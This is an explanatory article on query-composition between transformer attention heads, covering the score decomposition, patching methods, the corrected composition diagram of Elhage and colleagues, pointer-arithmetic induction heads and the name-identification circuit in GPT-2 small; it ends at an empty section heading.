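# Query-composition between attention heads and why it is rarely identified

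## What does it mean for one attention head to shape another's query?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind modern language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it produces a probability for every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often use to study these components, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

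In query-composition, usually shortened to Q-composition, an attention head in an earlier layer writes information at some position, and a head in a later layer uses that information to form its query, the vector that determines which positions the later head draws on. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, set it out along with matching ideas for keys and values.

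### The residual stream

Every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding, a learned vector that the model looks up in a table. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that encodes the position. From then on every head and every MLP adds its output to the stream, and every later component takes its input from there. In GPT-2 small the vector is 768 numbers long. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream at position $i$, as it arrives at a given layer, as

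$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_c \Delta_c(i)$$

where $t_i$ is the token at that position, the sum runs over all components in earlier layers, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ wrote there.

Everything below depends on the residual stream being a plain sum. The stream does no processing, which is why Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. What a head writes in layer 3 is still there in layer 9 unless a component in between has written its opposite. Two heads that share the stream need not affect each other, though. A head in GPT-2 small uses 64-dimensional vectors internally, so it reads from and writes to only a small part of the stream's 768-dimensional space. One head's output can easily fall outside the part that another head reads.

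### Queries, keys and values

Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, divides a head's work into computing how much information to move from each position and computing what information to move.

Call the position that receives the information the destination, $i$, and a position that might supply it a source, $j$. The head multiplies the stream at the destination by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. It multiplies the stream at each source by another matrix to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$. Loosely, the query stands for what the head is looking for and the key for what the source has to offer. The attention score measures how well they match. It is their dot product divided by a constant, the square root of the head dimension:

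$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

In GPT-2 small the constant is 8, the square root of 64. It keeps the scores in a moderate range and does not affect which source has the highest score.

The head then turns the scores at each destination into attention weights with a function called softmax. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are all positive and add up to one:

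$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Before this step, a GPT-type language model applies a causal mask. The model is trained to predict the next token, which it would not learn to do if it could look ahead. The mask sets the score of every source after the destination to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

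The information a head moves depends on a third matrix, $W_V$, which gives each source a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The head takes the attention-weighted average of these values, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the stream at the destination.

The four matrices matter only in pairs. One could double every query and halve every key, and the head would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore often work with two products. The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, sets the attention scores, and the OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, sets what the head copies and writes. In terms of the QK matrix, the score is

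$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) gives the same expression and calls it a bilinear form. This means the score is linear in the destination's stream when the source's stream is held fixed, and vice versa.

### Three kinds of composition

An earlier head's output is one of the terms summed to form a later head's input, and it can affect the later head in three ways. In Q-composition, the output at the destination position changes the later head's query. In K-composition, the output at a source position changes the key there, and so how well that position matches the queries of later positions. In V-composition, the output at a source position changes the value there, which the later head copies if it attends to that position.

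Nanda illustrates all three kinds of composition with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in", where the model has to predict what follows "in". An earlier component detects that the previous word is "located" and writes at "in" that a place name should follow. If a later head uses this information in its query, that is Q-composition. At "Tower", the head's key can use the information that the token ends a proper noun (K-composition), and its value can use the information that the thing is in Paris (V-composition).

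In V-composition, one head moves information from position A to B and a later head moves it from B to C, so the pair acts like a single head that moves it from A to C. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, and they get its attention pattern and its OV matrix by multiplying those of the two heads. Q- and K-composition cannot be reduced to a single head like this, because the earlier head's output goes through the later head's softmax and changes where that head attends.

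A head's query, key and value inputs all come from the residual stream, but a small experiment shows that the effect of an earlier layer's output depends on which of these inputs it enters. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs. Its task was to read three names, two of them the same, and output the name that occurs only once. Adhikari then subtracted the first layer's output from only one of the second head's inputs at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% when the subtraction was on the query input, by about 93% on the value input and by about 27% on the key input. These percentages are a poor guide to how much each kind of composition matters elsewhere, because the model had a vocabulary of only eight tokens and the subtraction gives the second head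 inputs that it never received in training.

### Splitting the attention score

The algebra behind Q-composition takes a few lines. Pick one earlier head and one later head. At each position, divide the stream that reaches the later head into two parts:

$$x_i = d_i + a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is what the earlier head wrote at position $i$, and $d_i$ is everything else: the embeddings and the output of all the other heads and MLPs. Do the same at the source, $x_j = d_j + a_j$, put both into the formula for the score, and multiply out:

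$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; a_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, a_j \;+\; a_i^\top W_{QK}\, a_j$$

| Term | Where the earlier head's output enters | Name |
|---|---|---|
| $d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j$ | nowhere | direct |
| $a_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j$ | at the destination | query-side (Q-composition) |
| $d_i^\top W_{QK}\, a_j$ | at the source | key-side (K-composition) |
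| $a_i^\top W_{QK}\, a_j$ | at both | joint |

Wang derives the same four terms and points out that the split is exact and that the terms coexist. It therefore makes little sense to sort pairs of heads into those that compose through the query and those that compose through the key. An earlier head writes at every position, so a pair will generally do both, and the size of the terms varies from pair to pair.

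It helps to look inside $a_i$. The earlier head is itself an attention head, and its output at $i$ is a weighted mix of material from earlier positions. Write $A'$ and $W'_{OV}$ for its attention weights and its OV matrix, and $x'_m$ for the stream it received at position $m$. The query-side term becomes

$$a_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j = \sum_m A'_{im}\, (W'_{OV}\, x'_m)^\top W_{QK}\, d_j$$

The earlier head moves information from position $m$ to position $i$, and the later head uses that information in its query at $i$ to score $j$. In a one-layer model, an attention score depends only on the two tokens it connects and their positions. With Q-composition, the attention from $i$ to $j$ can also depend on a third token elsewhere in the text.

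The joint term is harder to assign to queries or keys. It needs the earlier head's output on both sides, and Wang proves that it disappears whenever the later head cannot read that output on either side. Otherwise, where to count it is a matter of convention. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), for example, examines experiments that inject a concept into a model's activations and test whether the model can report it. The paper splits the resulting change in attention scores into a key term (the change in the keys times the new query) and a query term (the old keys times the change in the query). The new query includes the change in the query, so the joint part falls in the key term. Over the full context, removing the query term disturbed the attention weights between 0.63 and 1.63 times as much as removing the key term. The key term had the larger effect on the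 model's output in every comparison, which may be partly because it includes the joint part.

Real models add two complications, but the formula still holds. Before a head takes in the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies learned weights. Everything except the division is a fixed linear operation (plus a constant) that researchers can merge into the head's matrices. The division leaves one scaling factor per position, and the split remains exact if that factor is held at its actual value. But the earlier head's output also affects the factor, so removing that output rescales all the scores at the destination, making attention somewhat sharper or flatter. The second complication is rotary position encoding, used in many newer models, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The QK matrix therefore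 differs for each distance between source and destination, but the score is still bilinear, so it splits into the same four terms.

### When a change in the query does nothing

A large query-side term may not change where the later head attends. For example, suppose two sources compete at one destination, queries and keys have two numbers each, and we ignore the square-root scaling. The first source's key is (2, 0) and the second's is (2, 1). Without the earlier head, the query is (1, 0), so both scores are 2 and each source gets an attention weight of 0.5.

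Now the earlier head writes something at the destination that adds (0, −3) to the query. The first score stays at 2, and the second drops by 3, to −1. Softmax exponentiates these scores, giving $e^2$, about 7.39, and $e^{-1}$, about 0.37, then normalizes them to weights of about 0.95 and 0.05. The earlier head has removed most of the attention to the second source without changing anything at that source.

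Suppose instead that the earlier head adds (−1.5, 0) to the query. Both keys have a 2 in the first place, so both scores fall by 3, to −1. The weights are 0.5 and 0.5, as they were at the start. An addition twenty times as large in the same direction would lower both scores by 60 and give the same weights.

The reason is that softmax responds only to differences between scores. The ratio of two attention weights is

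$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}} = e^{\,s_{ij} - s_{im}}$$

and any amount common to both scores cancels out. Nanda makes the same observation about a model's final outputs, where adding a constant to the score of every candidate token leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For Q-composition it means that the query-side term matters only so far as it separates the sources from one another. The quantity to look at is $a_i^\top W_{QK}(d_j - d_m)$, the difference that the earlier head makes between source $j$ and source $m$. A researcher who measures only how much a query has moved, or how much one score has changed, can take an inert effect for an important one.

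### Rows and columns

The earlier head could have produced the same attention weights of 0.95 and 0.05 by changing the second source's key to lower its score. The result would be the same for that one destination but different for the rest of the text.

The later head's attention scores form a grid with a row for each destination and a column for each source. The causal mask blanks out everything above the diagonal. Changing the query at position $i$ alters only row $i$, which contains one destination's scores for all of its sources. Changing the key at position $j$ alters only column $j$, from row $j$ down, so it affects how much that position and every later one attend to a single source. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a new key at position 10 can affect attention at 991 destinations, while a new query at any position can affect it at only one.

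Query and key changes also differ in their effects because softmax normalizes each row of scores separately. A query change affects all the scores in a row, and some or all of that change can be a common shift, which softmax cancels. A key change at a single source affects only one score in the row, so it does not cancel. Key changes can cancel in the same way only when an earlier head writes much the same thing at every source.

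The causal mask also limits what information keys and queries can contain. The residual stream at position $j$ depends only on the tokens up to $j$, and so does the key computed from it. Suppose a sentence mentions two people and then names one of them again. The key at that person's first mention can't reflect the later repetition. For a head at the end of the sentence to avoid the first mention because the name appeared twice, the information about the repetition has to arrive through the query. The best-known case of Q-composition, the circuit GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name in such a sentence, has this form.

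Key-composition is better suited to facts that are available at the source from the start, such as which token came just before it. The model can store such a fact in the key once, and every later position can use it. With query-composition, the model would have to gather the information again at each destination. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, usually use key-composition.

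### Direct routes and routes through an MLP

Taken literally, the definition of Q-composition covers almost everything. A later head computes its query from the whole stream, which contains the output of every earlier head, so every earlier head contributes to the query. Nanda acknowledges this and calls composition a somewhat fuzzy concept. In practice, people use the word when the earlier output is an important part of the input and the later component actually uses it. Nanda also applies it to any component that writes to the stream, including MLPs and single neurons. Q-composition between two attention heads is narrower, but the earlier head's output can still reach the later head's query by different routes.

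On the direct route, the later head's query matrix acts on the earlier head's unmodified output, and the query-side term in the formula describes this. But an MLP between the two heads may take in the earlier head's output at the destination, combine it with other information and write a new result, which the later head then uses in its query. The earlier head has still changed the later head's query, and the information never leaves the destination, since an MLP works within a single position. The four-term formula does not capture this indirect effect, because an MLP is nonlinear, its output depends on all its inputs together, and the formula counts that output as part of $d_i$. The question hardly came up for Elhage and colleagues, who worked mainly with models that had no MLPs, but it arises in every ordinary language model.

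If the aim is to explain why a head attends where it does, it makes sense to count both the direct route and the route through an MLP, since both are real causes. Composition scores, which researchers compute from the weights of two heads, cover only the direct route, while experiments that change a head's output and measure how a later head's query changes often cover both. When the route runs through a third attention head, the Q-composition is between that head and the later one, and the first head contributes only indirectly.

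### Patching

Most of the evidence for Q-composition comes from experiments that change a head's output and observe the effect. The basic technique is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in a chosen respect, such as which name occurs twice. The researcher then reruns one prompt with a single component's output replaced by its value from the other prompt, and measures how much the model's answer changes. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) notes that the result depends on the choice of contrasting prompt, since patching detects a component only if it behaves differently on the two prompts.

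Activation patching shows that a component matters but not how, because the replaced output is passed on to everything downstream. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) explains that a head that shifts the answer may have acted on it directly or through a later component. Path patching narrows this down by letting the replacement affect only one chosen target. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends path patching as the last step of an investigation, to test which components interact directly once coarser patching has found the ones that matter.

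*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study of the name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small, describes a version in which the target can be the query of a particular head. It takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and store those outputs too.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, with the earlier head's output taken from the altered prompt and all other heads frozen at their original output. Record the query that the later head would now form.
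4. Run it on the original prompt once more, replace only that query with the recorded one, and measure the change in the answer.

In the third run, the MLPs and layer normalisation are recomputed with the change in place, so the result includes effects that reach the query from the earlier head through an MLP, but not those that pass through another attention head. A researcher can test the same pair of heads for K- or V-composition by targeting the later head's key or value instead of its query.

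## Why did the first studies find no query-composition?

Elhage and colleagues, who defined Q-composition, also looked for it in a trained model and reported none. They trained a small language model with two attention layers and no MLPs on ordinary text, then examined which of its heads composed with which. This is about the simplest setting in which the question makes sense, because a second-layer head can compose only with first-layer heads, and without MLPs the only path between them is direct.

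The first studies used only the weights. For every pair of heads, they multiplied the relevant matrices together and compared the size of the product with the size expected from random matrices of the same shape. Most pairs scored well below the random matrices. The only composition that stood out was K-composition with one first-layer head. The studies reported that this model had no significant Q- or V-composition, and that small two-layer models often, though not always, have the same simple structure.

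This first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two back. The second-layer heads that use its output are induction heads. Most of the other heads work alone and learn skip-trigrams, rules that make token C more likely when the current token is B and token A appeared somewhere earlier. Elhage and colleagues guess that a couple of induction heads were more useful to the model than the skip-trigram heads they replaced, and that no other use of composition was. If so, Q-composition is absent because a tiny model has so few heads.

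### The induction head they found

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. In the sequence A B C A, each letter stands for an arbitrary token, and the positions are numbered 1 to 4. At position 4, the model should predict B, because B followed A the first time.

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head at position 2 attends to position 1 and writes at position 2 that the token before it was A. It does the same everywhere, so position 3 receives "B came before" and position 4 receives "C came before".
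2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, A.
3. Its key at position 2 comes from what the first head wrote there, "A came before". This matches the query, so the head attends to position 2.
4. Its OV matrix copies the token at position 2, which is B, and raises the probability of B as the next token.

Each key describes the previous token, so the match occurs one position after the earlier A, where the answer is. The first head's output enters through the keys, so this is K-composition. If the current token has not appeared earlier, the second head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

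The evidence for this account is good. On a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary facts about language are no help, the heads still attended to the right places. The weights also support it. If a head matches each token with itself, the matrix that connects current tokens to preceding tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and it does. Elhage and colleagues had selected these heads for their large K-composition, so they considered whether this check was circular. They concluded that it was not, because a large product can have eigenvalues of either sign.

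Elhage and colleagues also checked their finding of no V-composition by removing every path in which one head copies what another head has already moved. The model's predictions got only slightly worse. This experiment holds all attention patterns fixed, so it cannot detect Q- or K-composition, which work by changing those patterns. They mention that variants of the method could isolate Q- or K-composition, but they published only the experiment for V-composition. The finding of no Q-composition therefore rested on the comparison of weights, which contained an error.

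### The correction

After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in a software library they had written to speed up calculations with large matrices. The bug affected one diagram, which showed how strongly the heads composed.

The diagram measured the size of a matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For K-composition, the library should have computed

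$$\lVert W_Q^\top W_K\, W'_O W'_V \rVert_F$$

where the primes mark the earlier head's matrices. This is the later head's QK matrix times the earlier head's OV matrix, and in these models it typically has 768 rows and 768 columns. To save time, the library moved a factor from one end of the product to the other and computed, for example,

$$\lVert W_K\, W'_O W'_V\, W_Q^\top \rVert_F$$

which needs only a 64-by-64 matrix. The shortcut is valid for eigenvalues, which is probably how it got into the code, but it can change the norm completely. Take

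$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

All the eigenvalues of $AB$ and $BA$ are zero. But $AB$ is the zero matrix, with norm 0, while $BA$ equals $A$ and has norm 1.

Reading the product from right to left shows what the faulty quantity measures. It takes the directions in the residual stream from which the later head builds its query, passes them through the earlier head, and measures how much of the result the later head's key picks up. The number is large only if the earlier head moves the same kind of information that the query contains. An induction head meets this condition because its query contains the current token and the previous-token head moves token information. Elhage and colleagues say that the diagram therefore responded very strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition.

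The same error affected the numbers for Q-composition, but with the roles of query and key swapped. The faulty number is therefore large only if the earlier head moves the kind of information the later head uses to build its keys. Many plausible cases of Q-composition would not meet that condition. In Nanda's Eiffel Tower example, the word "located" leads a later head to search for places. That head's keys describe places and are unrelated to the word "located", so the faulty measure could have been near zero however strongly the two heads composed.

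The corrected diagram shows more composition overall, but K-composition with the previous-token head remains as important as before. According to Elhage and colleagues, the main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. They do not say how much of this reliance is through keys and how much is through queries. The paper still includes its original sentence about Q- and V-composition, although the diagram that supported it was incorrect. The separate experiment supports the claim about V-composition but not the one about Q-composition.

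### Matching more than one token

A head that attends to the last several tokens is useful to an induction head when one token is not enough to identify the right place. In the sequence D A B E A C D A, at positions 1 to 8, the current token A has occurred twice before, followed once by B and once by C. The simple induction head looks for positions where the previous token was A. Positions 3 and 6 both match, so it cannot distinguish them.

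The token before the current A is D, which also came before the first A, while E came before the second, so the first A is the better match. For the later head to use this, the key at position 3 must also include that D occurred two tokens back, and the query at position 8 must also include that D came just before the current token. The D is at position 7, so an earlier head has to bring that information to position 8, where the later head uses it in its query. This is Q-composition, and it works together with K-composition, which supplies the information about D in the key.

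Elhage and colleagues describe such a combination in their 2021 paper. They report that other two-layer models develop a head that attends a bit further back than the previous token, presumably for this purpose, and they consider the additional composition in the corrected diagram consistent with this.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up published within months by the same group, states that the matching step relies on K-composition "and to a lesser extent Q-composition". It adds that as induction heads get more sophisticated, they shift information into their queries as well as their keys. The group's earlier finding of no Q-composition came from one small model and a faulty measure.

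### An induction head that works through the query

An induction head can also form without K-composition. Elhage and colleagues mention this possibility in a note, and Olsson and colleagues describe how it works. The method is called pointer arithmetic, after the programming technique of storing an item's memory address and adding one to reach the next item. Here the addresses are token positions.

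On the sequence A B C A, it goes as follows:

1. An earlier head at position 4 looks for other copies of the current token and attends to position 1. Researchers call this a duplicate-token head.
2. Its OV matrix copies the position of that token, so the residual stream at position 4 now contains "position 1".
3. The later head uses this in its query, and its weights shift the position forward by one. The query now asks for position 2.
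4. The key at position 2 contains that token's own position, so it matches. The head attends to position 2 and copies B.

| | Through the key | Through the query |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head | previous-token head | duplicate-token head |
| What it writes, and where | "A came before", at position 2 | "position 1", at position 4 |
| Later head's query at position 4 | the token A | position 1, shifted to position 2 |
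| Later head's key at position 2 | "A came before" | position 2 |
| Result | attends to position 2, copies B | attends to position 2, copies B |

The third step requires one fixed matrix that turns any position into the next one. If the model represents positions as evenly spaced points on a circle, a rotation by a fixed angle does this. Suppose positions 1 to 4 are at 30, 60, 90 and 120 degrees. The later head receives the vector for position 1, and its query matrix rotates that vector by 30 degrees, to 60 degrees. The dot products of this query with the four position vectors are the cosines of the angles between them, which are 0.87, 1, 0.87 and 0.5. If the head's weights multiply these by 20, softmax gives position 2 an attention weight of 0.88, positions 1 and 3 about 0.06 each, and position 4 almost nothing.

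One circle can't distinguish all the positions in a real text. With steps of 30 degrees, position 13 would look the same as position 1. Sinusoidal position embeddings therefore use many circles that turn at different speeds. GPT-2 small learns its 1,024 position vectors in training, but they also form roughly a helix, so rotation is a natural operation there too.

Pointer arithmetic works poorly when the current token has several earlier copies, because a duplicate-token head that attends to two copies writes the average of their positions. In the example with a single circle, suppose the copies are at positions 1 and 5, or 30 and 150 degrees. Their average points to 90 degrees, and after the shift the query points to 120 degrees, which is position 4, when the right answers are 2 and 6. With K-composition, every position that follows a copy has a matching key, so the head can divide its attention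 among them. Using many circles reduces the problem for pointer arithmetic, as does an earlier head that picks out a single copy.

### How the position signal rules it out

The model that Elhage and colleagues studied could not have used pointer arithmetic, whatever it learned, because its residual stream contained no positions to copy. Where GPT-2 adds its position vectors to the stream itself, Elhage and colleagues added theirs only to the inputs of the query and key calculations:

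$$q_i = W_Q(x_i + p_i), \qquad k_j = W_K(x_j + p_j), \qquad v_j = W_V\, x_j$$

where $p_i$ is the vector for position $i$. A head can still use positions to decide where to attend, which is all that a previous-token head needs. But the value, the only thing a head passes on, contains no position vector. The second step of pointer arithmetic fails, since the duplicate-token head can find the earlier A but cannot report where it was. Elhage and colleagues say in their technical notes that the design excludes algorithms based on pointer arithmetic. They preferred it to rotary encoding, which also excludes them, because rotary encoding distorts the QK matrix and so makes heads harder to analyse.

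This mattered more because many later models used rotary encoding instead of GPT-2's scheme. *Round and Round We Go!* (2024) reports that both Llama 3 and Gemma use it. Rotary encoding rotates each pair of numbers in a query or key at its own speed and, as Nanda points out, adds nothing to the residual stream.

| Scheme | Where position enters | Can a head copy a position vector? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
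| Learned embeddings | residual stream | yes | GPT-2 |
| Sinusoidal embeddings, standard form | residual stream | yes | the original transformer |
| Embeddings added only for queries and keys | inputs to queries and keys | no | the two-layer model |
| Rotary encoding | the queries and keys themselves | no | Llama 3, Gemma |

With rotary encoding, part of pointer arithmetic remains possible. If the stream at the destination contained the information "five tokens back", a query matrix could turn it into a rotation that gives the highest score to the source five positions earlier. Q-composition could then determine how far back the head attends. But the model has no easy way to get that information, because a head's output doesn't automatically include the distance to the token it attended to.

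These restrictions apply only to Q-composition that uses positions. A head in the two-layer model could still have moved a token, or any other fact about the text, to a later position for another head to use in its query. The positional scheme therefore explains why the model had no pointer-style query-based induction heads, but not why other Q-composition was missing, if it was.

### Recovering position from the causal mask

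A model without position vectors in its residual stream may still be able to compute token positions, because the causal mask limits each token to attending to itself and earlier tokens. A token at position 2 can attend to two tokens, while one at position 100 can attend to 100. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly, and the text begins with a special token that the head's OV matrix marks distinctly. At position $i$ that token gets a weight of $1/i$, so its mark in the head's output has a strength of 0.5 at position 2, 0.1 at position 10 and 0.01 at position 100. This output adds a position signal to the residual stream, which later heads can copy.

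A two-layer model has too few layers to do pointer arithmetic with a position signal that it must first create. One layer would have to create the signal, a second would copy it from the earlier occurrence of the current token, and a third would use it in a query. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the stream at the start, so it needs only two layers for pointer arithmetic.

This kind of signal is also too coarse for a head to move exactly one token forward in a long text. The strengths at positions 2 and 3 are 0.5 and 0.33, which a later head can easily distinguish, but at positions 500 and 501 they differ by only 0.000004. A model could combine several such signals to get a more precise position, or use approximate positions, which are enough for some purposes.

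Models may also track positions in units other than tokens. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda discusses position signals that a model computes for whole words, and conjectures that much sophisticated attention circuitry plausibly consists of heads passing such signals to each other. If so, Q-composition based on positions could be common even in models with rotary encoding, though a signal for "the second name in the list" would look quite different from the position vectors in GPT-2.

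### Evidence from trained models

The most direct report of a query-based induction head comes from Olsson and colleagues, who say they have seen evidence of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2. They describe the mechanism but give no measurements and don't name the heads involved, so it is unclear how many of GPT-2's induction heads use it or how much those heads depend on it.

The first half of the mechanism has independent support. The post *duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2* identifies three first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that give almost all their attention to tokens identical to the current one. In one of them, head 0.1 (layer 0, head 1), attention to these copies falls off exponentially with distance. This would help with the averaging problem, because it makes the most recent copy dominate. But duplicate-token heads have other possible uses, and finding them does not show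 that a later head shifts a copied position by one.

Olsson and colleagues could not measure pointer arithmetic in their main experiments. They analysed 34 models, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and say that these models could not use pointer arithmetic because they did not add positions to the residual stream. The two papers that established what researchers know about induction heads thus relied on models that could build these heads through keys but not through pointer arithmetic.

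The way researchers count induction heads in larger models also hides the difference. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by an interpretability researcher, points out that the term has two definitions. Elhage and colleagues define an induction head by its mechanism, a pair of heads joined by K-composition. Olsson and colleagues define it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and makes it more likely as the next token. A head that uses pointer arithmetic also passes this test. The post names pointer arithmetic as an alternative mechanism and argues that researchers should not assume from the behavioural test that a head in layer 28 of a large model works like one in a two-layer model. It adds that later experiments found that even in the two-layer model, the induction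 heads use many more paths than the simple account includes.

Path patching could distinguish the two kinds, which high scores on repeated random tokens cannot do. On the sequence A B C A, the test for the key route would patch the previous-token head's output at position 2 into the later head's key. The test for the query route would patch the duplicate-token head's output at position 4 into the later head's query.

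Olsson and colleagues give another reason not to generalise from the two-layer model. Early in training, all their models with more than one layer go through an abrupt change in which induction heads form and the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They argue that induction heads cause most of this improvement. They think the strongest alternative explanation is that other kinds of composition form at the same time. They note that larger models have more heads, and so have room for Q- and K-composition that small models lack. This fits their earlier guess about why the two-layer model used composition for little besides induction. It also means that a lack of Q-composition in a two-layer model is only weak evidence about a model with 40 layers.

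### Later studies of key-composition

Induction heads became the standard example of composition, and later researchers often started from both the circuit and its key-based explanation. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, again trained a two-layer model without MLPs and used composition scores to follow the induction circuit as it formed. The heads that would form the circuit began to compose between steps 900 and 6,500, before most of the changes in their attention patterns. This finding is useful for timing, but only covers composition the researchers already expected.

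In another study, the choice of measure determined which side of the match the researchers would see. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to copy repeated segments of random sequences. They tested it on segments longer than any in training, with tokens drawn from a different distribution. At first the model learned only which tokens were common. Then its errors dropped abruptly on both kinds of sequence, and at the same time two scores for how well the layers fit together rose sharply.

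Both scores compare the second layer's QK matrix with the first layer's OV matrix, in the order that tests for K-composition. Testing for Q-composition in the same way would require transposing the QK matrix, so that the first layer's output enters on the query side. Song and colleagues had good reason to expect K-composition, since their model used rotary encoding and had only two layers, too few for pointer arithmetic. But a high score for K-composition doesn't show whether Q-composition is also present.

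The label can also hide Q-composition that is part of the mechanism. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri et al., 2024) studied a six-layer model with one head per layer that finds paths through 16-node trees. The input lists the tree's connections, each as a parent followed by its child, then gives a goal and the root. The model has to output the path from the root to the goal, and it got 99.7% of unseen trees completely right.

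It works backwards from the goal. The first head copies each parent to its child's position and the goal to the final position. The second head, at the final position, attends to the position in the list where the goal appears as a child and retrieves the parent stored there. The third head attends to the position where that parent appears as a child and retrieves its parent, and so on, one level per layer.

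Brinkmann and colleagues list K-composition and V-composition as the two ways to build an induction head, and attribute their own heads to K-composition. By the definitions used here, their description fits Q-composition better. A simple classifier could not recover the goal from the path positions before the first layer (it scored 0.03 out of 1) but recovered it perfectly afterwards, so the first head must have moved it there. The second head then searches for the goal, so its query depends on what the first head wrote. The key it matches is the child's own token, which was at that position from the start. The first head also supplied the parent that the second head retrieves, which is V-composition.

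The same reasoning applies further up the tree, where the node each head looks for depends on the previous head's result. Brinkmann and colleagues tested these intermediate results by replacing each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. The model kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five steps. This supports the claim that each head passes on a particular node, but it doesn't separately test whether the next head uses that node in its query. Path patching into the query would test this.

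## How do heads in GPT-2 small tell later heads which name to ignore?

The best-established case of Q-composition comes from a sentence-completion task called indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". *Interpretability in the Wild* explains how GPT-2 small does this task. The researchers patched earlier heads directly into later heads' queries, which the studies of small two-layer models had not done.

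They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the repeated name's. A logit is the number the model gives each candidate token before converting these numbers to probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences.

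### From the second "John" to the answer

The full circuit has 26 heads. Its main path runs as follows (head 7.3 is head 3 in layer 7):

1. At the second "John", two duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0) attend to the first "John" and write its position. Two induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) attend to the word after it, "went", and supply much the same information.
2. At the last word, "to", four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" and copy this information to "to". These are the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.
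3. Three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), also at "to", use the information in their queries. It lowers their attention to "John" and leaves most of it on "Mary".
4. The name movers copy "Mary" and raise its logit.

The S-inhibition heads copy what the earlier heads wrote, which is V-composition. They then affect the name movers through Q-composition, which takes place entirely at "to", the destination.

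The researchers found these heads in reverse order, working back from the output. They paired each sentence with a copy containing three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. Then they replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its value from the copy. Only a few of these replacements had a large effect, and replacing those of the name movers lowered the logit difference most. On average, the name movers gave the right name 0.59 of their attention. The more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its logit (correlation above 0.81).

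The weights are consistent with this. When the researchers passed names through the name movers' OV matrices, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A name mover outputs whichever name it attends to, but this doesn't explain why it attends to Mary.

### The test on the queries

For each earlier head, the researchers replaced its output with the value from the copy, but only where that output enters the name movers' queries. Patching any one of four heads, called the S-inhibition heads, significantly reduced the logit difference. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

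Both the attention and the answer changed, so softmax did not cancel out the change in the queries. The patch altered only the queries, though the S-inhibition heads' output may reach them directly or through an MLP.

If the model relies on detecting repetition, then repeating Mary as well should cause errors. When the researchers added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. It did so only 0.4% of the time when the extra sentence repeated John instead. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

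### A token signal and a position signal

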